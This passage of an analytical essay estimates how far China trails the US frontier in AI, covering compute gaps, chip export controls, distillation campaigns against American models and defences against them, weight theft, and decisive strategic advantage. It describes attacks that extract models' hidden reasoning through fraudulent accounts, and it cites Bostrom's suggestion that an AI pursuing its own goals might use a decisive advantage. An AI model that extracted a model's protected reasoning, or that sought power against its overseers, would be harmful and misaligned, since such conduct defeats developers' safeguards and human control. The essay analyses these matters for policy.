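The national shares of AI compute given earlier make $k$ about 5, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives almost identical shares. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also uses a fivefold gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares companies instead of countries, and finds that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap in production is even larger, as the United States makes about 50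 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

The table gives the wait in months for these values of $k$.

| Leader's compute advantage ($k$) | $g \times h = 3$ | $g \times h = 6$ | $g \times h = 13$ | $g \times h = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| 16 | 30 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| 50 | 43 | 26 | 18 | 11 |

A fivefold gap with $g \times h = 13$ and a sixteenfold gap with $g \times h = 60$ both give a lag of eight months, which is close to China's measured lag without any separate allowance for distillation. The institute's explanation may well be right, but the agreement between 13 minus 6.5 months and the measured lag is only weak evidence for it.

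Company figures are better for predicting the lag today, because companies train the models. National figures would matter more if the Chinese government pooled the country's chips in a single project. If the United States had five times China's compute and five American companies shared it equally, each would have about as much as the pooled Chinese project. In practice the largest American companies each have more chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to the Hindustan Times, so the project would still start behind. But the gap would be much smaller than sixteenfold, and the lag might shrink to a few months. Pooling would take time, since the chips are in many places and already in use, and the American government could respond by pooling too.

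#### Europe and South Korea

The formula helps a little to explain why China should count as a frontier state when Europe doesn't. China has almost three times the EU's compute in the dataset that Negele and colleagues used. With $g \times h = 13$, that difference amounts to almost five months of lag. This is a reason to expect China to reach transformative AI before Europe, which the overlapping measurements of their lags couldn't establish. But it justifies treating them differently in the argument only if the decisive period ends during those five months.

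The formula can be far off, as it was for South Korea. The start-up Motif had about a sixtieth of the compute that xAI may have used for Grok 4, the largest American training run in the earlier comparison. With $g \times h = 13$, the formula puts Motif about 19 months behind, but its measured lag in July was between five and just over 11 months. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, as Epoch AI points out, which explains part of the discrepancy. Motif could also learn from many published models and papers. For a follower that can do this, the compute gap alone overstates how long catching up takes.

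### Why a follower can keep catching up and stay behind

Better algorithms help the leader as well as the follower. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of this. Money $i$ buys an amount of compute $f_h(i)$, which depends on the price of chips, and algorithms turn that compute into performance $p$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

As computing hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given amount of money also buys better performance, which benefits the leader too. They call this the *performance effect*.

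For example, suppose performance rises by one point each time compute doubles, and better algorithms add two points each year, as much as a fourfold increase in compute would. The leader has 16 units of compute and starts at four points. The follower has one unit and starts at zero. After two years the follower reaches four points, where the leader began, but the leader is now at eight. If neither changes its budget and both use the same algorithms, the follower will always be two years behind, even though each year it matches a model that was recently the best in the world.

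Premise 2 describes this situation. Falling costs guarantee that followers will eventually build transformative AI, but they don't shorten the lag. The lag shortens if the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's, or if $g$ rises and the follower can use the new methods too.

Followers can also catch up completely if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the developer with the most compute has almost no advantage there. Some uses of transformative AI may have a similar ceiling, such as running a warehouse, where a model that already does the job perfectly can't improve. In a contest, though, a small advantage can matter a lot, because one side gains by doing better than the other. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples, and cyber attack and defence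 seem to belong with them. That makes a ceiling less likely in the areas that matter most to the balance of power.

In practice the leader's budget grows. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Until it leaks or someone else discovers it, a secret method that halves the compute the leader needs has the same effect as doubling $k$. With $g \times h = 13$, that would add about three months to the follower's wait.

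AI that does AI research could make this much more important. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. If the leader's secret methods improved three times as much as the follower's methods in one year, a sixteenfold advantage would become equivalent to a 48-fold one, and the wait would grow from 13 to 18 months. But if the new methods spread quickly, $g$ would rise for everyone and the lag would shrink. How automated research affects the lag therefore depends heavily on how well the leader keeps its secrets.

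### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Some people expect Chinese laboratories to overcome the compute gap because they have to be efficient. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that export controls and limited capital constrain Chinese developers' access to compute, especially for start-ups. A laboratory in that position has a strong reason to look for savings. It can also take more risks, as Epoch AI points out, because a failed experiment costs much less on a small training run than on a large one.

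There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories are inventive. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's R1 used roughly a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is speculative.

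Epoch AI still expects laboratories with more compute to innovate faster. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, so a shortage of chips slows the search for more efficient algorithms. Some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer, also save more compute at a larger scale. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and almost all current language models are based on it. Richer laboratories can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

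DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so its American rivals can use them. To make up for a sixteenfold gap in computing power, Chinese laboratories would need methods 16 times as efficient as the Americans' and would have to keep that lead. This seems very unlikely while the Americans can read their papers.

Copying is a more plausible way to keep up than inventing better methods. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learned every detail on release day would still have to train its own model. If that took three months, as Epoch AI supposes, the leader would have three more months to move ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could simply copy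 what works.

Epoch AI concludes that compute-poor laboratories probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it admits that the evidence is limited. This seems right. Scarcity probably makes Chinese laboratories more careful with their chips, which may help explain why their lag is shorter than one would expect from the compute gap alone, but it is a poor reason to expect them to take the lead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality.

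### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has tried to keep $k$ large by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The US and Dutch governments also stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

Chinese laboratories still trained competitive models under the export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that such controls affect individual training runs less than a whole ecosystem. A determined company can usually collect enough chips for one important model, but it is much harder for a country to find enough for thousands of experiments and hundreds of millions of users. A strong Chinese model therefore does not prove that the controls have failed, though RAND also criticises American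 officials for taking months to close known gaps in them.

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get them in several ways:

- **Buying.** In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing told its companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. They bought more than a million of Nvidia's graphics cards instead, which fall just below the limits in the export rules.
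- **Smuggling.** One network moved, or tried to move, chips worth at least $160 million, some under a made-up brand name. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.
- **Renting.** This is the largest source. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in South-East Asia.

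In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia carrying their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The White House has also claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

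### The American rule of November 2026

Renting grew because the law was unclear. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a rule from October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule didn't say whether the ban covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold only their computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the US Commerce Department's export rules, had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export.

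On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict the practice. Under its main test, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

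Companies can still apply for licences under the rule, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or until mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned. There may also be a legal dispute over whether BIS has power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered renting.

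The limit of 750 chips allows a serious training run. If each H100 does 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, 750 of them could do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. They couldn't also run many experiments or serve many customers. A company might get around the limit by renting just under 750 chips from each of several data centres, since the rule adds up capacity only across linked sites.

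Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents half of its compute abroad and loses all of that rented compute. Its compute disadvantage would double from 16-fold to 32-fold, and with $g \times h = 13$ its wait would grow by about three months. Slower growth could hurt it more than a single loss. If $g$ is 3, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute waits 13 months when its compute quadruples every year, and almost 19 months when it only doubles.

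The formula can also show whether the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants is feasible. With $g \times h = 13$, a 12-month lead from compute alone requires a 13-fold advantage, which the United States already has according to the Institute for Progress's figures. A 24-month lead requires a 169-fold advantage. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore looks unattainable unless the controls also slow the growth of Chinese compute or the leader keeps its better methods secret.

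The first reports suggest the rule is having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres have spare capacity. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. These reports came within two weeks of the rule's release, so they may reflect companies' caution more than a lasting loss of compute.

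The rule also affects states outside the proposed focus on the United States and China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. A Brazilian company that wants to train its own model therefore faces a licensing requirement that an American company building a data centre in Brazil can avoid.

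Epoch AI doubts that the gap between American and Chinese AI will narrow much over the next two or three years, because China will struggle to get enough chips. It is much less certain about later years, when China may be able to make far more good chips of its own.

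## Catching up by learning from the leader's models

A trailing developer that lacks the resources to discover a skill itself can train its model to imitate a model that already has it. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale, and some analysts think it has roughly halved China's lag. If those analysts are right, the lag depends partly on which models American companies choose to sell access to, because a developer has to use a model to imitate it.

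### How distillation works

A model called the teacher supplies training data for another model, called the student. The developer starts with a student that already handles language well, sends the teacher many questions, and saves the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows. If the developer can check the answers, such as by running the code, it can throw out the wrong ones. The student then learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

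For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave that token a 10 per cent chance, it adds 2.3 to the sum, and if the student gave it 90 per cent, it adds only 0.1. Every token adds to the sum, so the student gets a correction at each one.

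Reinforcement learning provides much less information for the same amount of computing. The model attempts a problem, and a program marks the final answer right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time. It will write about 10 million tokens for every success, and the mark doesn't show which steps were good. A follower could get a correct solution from a reliable teacher for the price of 10,000 tokens. Developers reduce the waste by starting with easier problems, but the first to train a model in a skill still has to pay for many failed attempts.

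DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 compared reinforcement learning with imitation of R1, using the same base model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent after imitating R1.

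These results show that imitation works well when small models learn mathematics from a much stronger one. They are weaker evidence about whether a company could catch up with a rival this way. DeepSeek had complete access to its own teacher model's reasoning, which a company imitating a rival's model would not have, and a model already near the frontier has less to learn.

### Does hiding the reasoning help?

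American companies usually show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much the hidden reasoning helps someone distill a model. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cyber security tasks. It trained one copy on the exact reasoning and another on only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers see. It then measured the students' cyber skills.

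At first, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training, that student did better only when both could use the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested. With less computing, the other student did better.

OpenAI says the results suggest that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a serious rival would do the further training and could then get much of the benefit from material every customer can see. Still, if transformative AI needs a lot of computing for each hard task, the setting where the exact reasoning helped is probably the one that matters.

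### The American accusations

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

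Some of the details can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before most of those models existed, and three of them (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so that data could have affected only the last part of the training.

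Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made the same accusation against seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. According to Anthropic, the laboratories got around its ban on Chinese customers by using resellers and false identities.

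Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens at $25 per million, the whole collection would cost about $19 million. The token count and price are both guesses, and long questions would raise the cost, but the estimate is well below the $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, anyone who judged Kimi through Moonshot's service may have been partly judging Claude. Tests on downloaded weights don't have this problem. Anthropic doesn't claim that this rerouting distorted any benchmark results.

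#### The Chinese replies

None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's first accusations when TechInformed published its report. In July Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In September OpenAI said that people linked to Moonshot were at the centre of a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

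Other replies accept that distillation happens but dispute that it is wrong. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a "widely accepted industry technique" and puts the American complaints in scare quotes. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American beliefs about how China acquires AI shape policy "whether fully substantiated or not". The Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think training on American models is unethical, because American developers trained those models on text they took freely from the internet. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

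Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all have an interest in blaming Chinese success on copying, and outsiders haven't seen the account records. Large-scale distillation probably still happened, since several companies and agencies report it separately. The claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development is much less certain. Even Anthropic also credits Chinese laboratories' talent and their skill at getting around chip controls.

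### How many months is it worth?

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which thinks distillation cuts a 13-month American lead by 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based this estimate on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times, which reports his estimate, puts the lag at three to six months, so distillation would shorten it by a little under three to six months. Khan's estimate agrees in proportion with the previous one, but both may rely on the same figures for compute.

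The formula from the previous section converts IFP's estimate from months into compute. When $g \times h$ is 13, a 6.5-month gain is equivalent to having four times the compute. 80,000 Hours uses the same multiple for distillation, so its figure is probably another version of IFP's estimate and shouldn't count as separate support.

IFP's result depends heavily on the size of the American compute advantage, and also on the present lag, which is seven months by Epoch AI's average, or nine if we add ChinaTalk's two months for models that American companies hold back. The table shows how much time distillation would still have to account for in each case, if $g \times h$ is 13 and nothing else affects the lag.

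| American compute advantage | Lag from compute alone | Left to explain if the lag is 7 months | Left to explain if the lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 months | 1 month | None |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 16-fold | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50-fold | 18 months | 11 months | 9 months |

Distillation would hardly matter if the advantage were fivefold, the figure the AI Futures Project uses for the two countries as wholes. The company figures suit this calculation better, so the 10-fold and 16-fold rows are more plausible, and they leave two to six months for distillation to explain. ChinaTalk's extra two months don't fit well with its conclusion that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to learn from. If the true lag is nine months and learning from those models saves at least 6.5 months, the lag without them should be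 at least 15.5 months.

The R1 experiments are also a weak basis for an estimate in months. They measured how much small student models gained on tests such as mathematics, at a company that could see all of the teacher model's reasoning. A large student near the frontier should gain less per example, although Chinese companies have allegedly collected far more examples. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction: if IFP's historical trend includes companies that were already copying one another, 13 months is too short for a follower that copies nothing.

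ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months understates what China gains from following. Developers pay a lot for new datasets and training exercises, which sellers offer to others months later for much less. Researchers also talk to each other and read each other's papers. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. The correction is useful because blocking distillation would not stop the later discounts or the exchange of ideas.

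Epoch AI gives an example of catching up that may have needed little distillation, since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start. Several laboratories still built their own reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less compute. Just knowing that the approach worked may have saved them a lot of time.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag since early 2025 points to distillation, because Chinese companies would release a model a few months after copying an American one. But we would also expect a steady lag if Chinese companies had a constant fraction of American compute and never copied anything. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides somewhat better evidence. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and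 acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. However, this is only one company, and Zhang might prefer this explanation for falling behind to others.

Two to six months seems a fair range for distillation alone, with perhaps a few more for other kinds of imitation.

### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their protections in the autumn. Anthropic limited how saved reasoning can move between accounts and models, trained filters to recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported on 12 October that distillers were getting 90 to 99 per cent less data, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic says the filters wrongly block fewer than one request in 1,000. The Hindustan Times estimates the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

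OpenAI tested its protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. The attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, OKDIARIO reports that the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

Both companies measured their own success, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its protections will hold. Even if the numbers are right, cutting the data by 90 to 99 per cent probably reduces the benefit by much less, because the first examples of a skill usually teach a student model more than the later ones. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by that much would leave between 1.5 and 15 million, and DeepSeek tripled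 a small model's score with 800,000 examples.

Companies that distil a leader's models can also switch to another leader's. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) repeats claims from anonymous sources that the two companies turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and relied heavily on it for Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the claims are true, how much followers can learn depends largely on the leading company with the weakest defences, and Anthropic's efforts were of limited use until OpenAI's defences caught up in November.

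Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to edit files and run tests can see every action it takes, even if the reasoning is hidden, and can check whether the resulting program works. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax's campaign focused on this kind of work and made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. Coding is also where protection matters most to the argument about transformative AI, since AI research consists largely of writing and testing software.

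Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was sceptical in July that the Americans could stop distillation. The autumn results are a reason for slightly more optimism, and China's lag will eventually provide a better test. If distillation shortens that lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. A lag can't grow by more than one month per month, so the full effect could not appear before the spring of 2027. Even then, it would be hard to separate from the effect of November's restrictions on rented chips.

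### Models that the leader doesn't sell

Keeping a model private prevents distillation better than any filter. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Chinese developers could still distill the models it sells, so they would miss only the newest skills.

A simple model shows what a delay would do. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind when they can copy new American models at once, and 13 months behind if they can't copy anything. If American companies delay public access by $r$ more months, China's true lag becomes

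$$F = \min(7 + r,\ 13).$$

A six-month delay raises the true lag from seven months to 13. A longer delay does not increase it further, because by then the Chinese laboratories could build the model without help. The lag between *public* models is the true lag minus the delay, $F - r$. It stays at seven months for any delay up to six months, and then shrinks. With a 12-month delay, Chinese public models would seem to be only one month behind, while the true lag was still 13 months. ChinaTalk does not use the formula but similarly expects delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

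Premise 2 depends on the lag when transformative AI first exists. Today's measured lag of five to nine months comes from a period in which American companies sold most of their best models soon after finishing them. If the first company to build transformative AI kept it private, followers couldn't learn from it just when doing so would help them most. On the figures above, China would then build transformative AI 13 months after the leader instead of seven, and would miss a 12-month decisive period.

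The leader might not keep its best model private, though. Selling models pays for the chips, and a company that withheld its best one could lose customers to an American rival that did not. Even when the model is available, an imitator needs a strong base model and enough compute to train and run it. The leading model's outputs also don't show how its developer organises thousands of experiments, and Chinese researchers told the Hindustan Times that self-improving AI may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

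The cyber results only partly fit this account. Kimi K3 had not repeated the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, and the American agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Access to that model was evidently not enough for Z.ai to catch up by the summer.

### If the leader slows down

The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't pass it. This contradicts the common assumption that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would continue at the same speed and overtake them. Similarly, a Chinese technology blog paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the frontier.

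In the extreme case where American companies stopped improving their models completely, the same figures imply that Chinese laboratories would learn nearly all they could from the best American models in about seven months. They would then have nothing better to copy. Their own methods and chips would reach that level only after 13 months, so they would overtake the American companies about six months later than the measured lag suggests. It might take even longer, because they also use algorithms that American researchers discover.

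The water-skier analogy therefore overstates China's dependence. Chinese laboratories have their own researchers and a growing supply of chips, and would keep advancing even if American laboratories stopped for a long time.

ChinaTalk expects milder restrictions, such as a limit on American companies' compute or on their use of AI to automate research, to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies had 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals and a limit halved it, the Chinese lag due to compute would fall from 13 months to about ten. A ban on automated research could reduce the lead more if Chinese companies remained free to automate and AI is already making American progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic.

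Dario Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. The measured lead probably understates how long they could slow down, because some of China's speed comes from following them. For the same reason, a US rule could slow Chinese developers without an agreement with China, although a long slowdown would still need one.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas distillation takes a lot of data and a training run and produces only an approximation. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second could copy in about three and a half hours. Companies can limit how fast data leaves their systems, but a thief who gets past their security could eliminate a lag of many months within days.

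Withholding a model also does not protect it from theft, because the weights exist whether or not the company sells access to them. If the first transformative AI stayed private, followers could not distil it and would have a much stronger reason to steal it. The US government has probably not solved the problem of protecting weights, since IFP recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies and outside experts agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility.

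A thief would still be behind the leader, because it would have one model while the leader worked on the next, and it would need chips to run many copies. But it could train on all of the stolen model's reasoning without restriction, and use the model for research. Theft matters for premise 2 because $F$ could be close to zero for a state that succeeded. The accusations from Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies are about models' outputs and reasoning, so they are little evidence of how likely such a theft is.

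### What this does for other states

Developers outside China could also use distillation, and those in countries such as France and South Korea can buy access to American models openly. But OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its outputs to build competing models, and a company with American customers and investors has more to lose from breaking a contract than one that OpenAI already refuses to serve. American companies could give an ally's developers permission to distill their models, which would shorten that ally's lag at little expense.

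Developers elsewhere can more easily learn from Chinese open-weight models, if the licences allow it. But Chinese developers are themselves learning from the leader's models, so the delays add up. If a Chinese model is seven months behind the frontier when it comes out and a Korean company needs three months to learn from it, the Korean model arrives at least ten months behind. This approach could help a country with engineers and some chips stay within a year of the frontier, but the country would still trail China.

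States without strong developers benefit mainly by downloading the resulting models. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude, cuts data harvesting*, Anthropic says that Z.ai extracted cyber skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government body judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If this is right, any government or criminal group with enough hardware can now use some of those skills without the original safeguards. Better defences against distillation would lengthen the wait for all of them, since it depends on how soon someone publishes a good enough model.

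Theft could help a few states much more than distillation. Russia has capable intelligence services but no developer near the frontier, so distillation offers it little, while a stolen model would put it years ahead of anything it could train. It would still struggle to get enough chips to run the model at scale. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency but can't legally buy advanced chips, so getting the hardware might be harder for it than stealing the model.

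## Which outcomes a lead of months can settle

China's best public models are probably five to nine months behind American ones, and most other countries are further back. Premise 3 is that this is long enough for the most lasting outcomes to take shape before followers catch up. Premise 4 is that the actors who shape those outcomes are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. Both depend on how much a leader can do with a few months. A seven-month lead would hardly give a country power over its rivals at the pace of 2024, but it might if those months contained a decade of progress.

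### From months to capability

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every $d$ months, a leader who is $L$ months ahead has a longer time horizon than the follower by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the doubling time is now about four months, down from seven.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
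| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

With a factor of 3.4, the follower's models can do tasks that take a little over a week when the leader's can do tasks that take a month. With a factor of 128, the follower's models can do two days' work when the leader's can do a year's. Nobody knows how to convert either factor into military or economic power. But a country whose AI needs new instructions every two days, while its rival's can complete year-long research projects, is clearly in a different position from one that is a few weeks' work behind.

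The large numbers on the right hold only if the lag stays the same when progress speeds up, and it might not. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls overnight from four months to one, while a follower seven months behind still takes four. The leader starts 1.75 doublings ahead and gains another three-quarters of a doubling each month, so it needs seven months to build a 128-fold lead. If it hits a bottleneck after three months, its lead is only 16-fold and the follower can begin to catch up. After seven months the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The lag stays at seven months if the follower can then speed up in the same way, and otherwise it grows.

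The lag could also shrink. If the leader's new methods leaked immediately, both sides would speed up together and the leader would stay 1.75 doublings ahead. At one doubling a month, that is a lag of less than two months. The same acceleration could leave the leader about three times ahead or 128 times ahead, depending mainly on how well it keeps its methods secret. Anthropic is trying to protect its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions in METR's November report, partly because publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

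### The case that a short lead could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using it to mean a technological or other advantage big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. To judge whether one project could gain such an advantage, he compared the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the time between the leading project and the next. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition takes months or a few years, and most of the forecasts that worry people in 2026 fall in that range.

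Bostrom also pointed out that having such an advantage doesn't mean using it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and didn't try to rule the world. He suggested that human governments hold back because they dislike large gambles and find it hard to act as one, and that an AI pursuing its own goals might not be held back by either.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, are particularly interested in how fast a software intelligence explosion could be. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve algorithms so quickly that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. This would not require new factories or power stations, so the usual reasons for expecting slow change would not apply. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that there was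 about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years' worth into the same period.

Suppose a leader makes three years' progress in one year while a follower that started seven months behind continues at the old pace. At the end of the year, the follower is 31 months behind, measured at the old pace. If time horizons double every four months at that pace, the leader's is more than 200 times as long as the follower's. Analysts measuring the follower's lag in the usual way at the start of the year might not have seen anything alarming.

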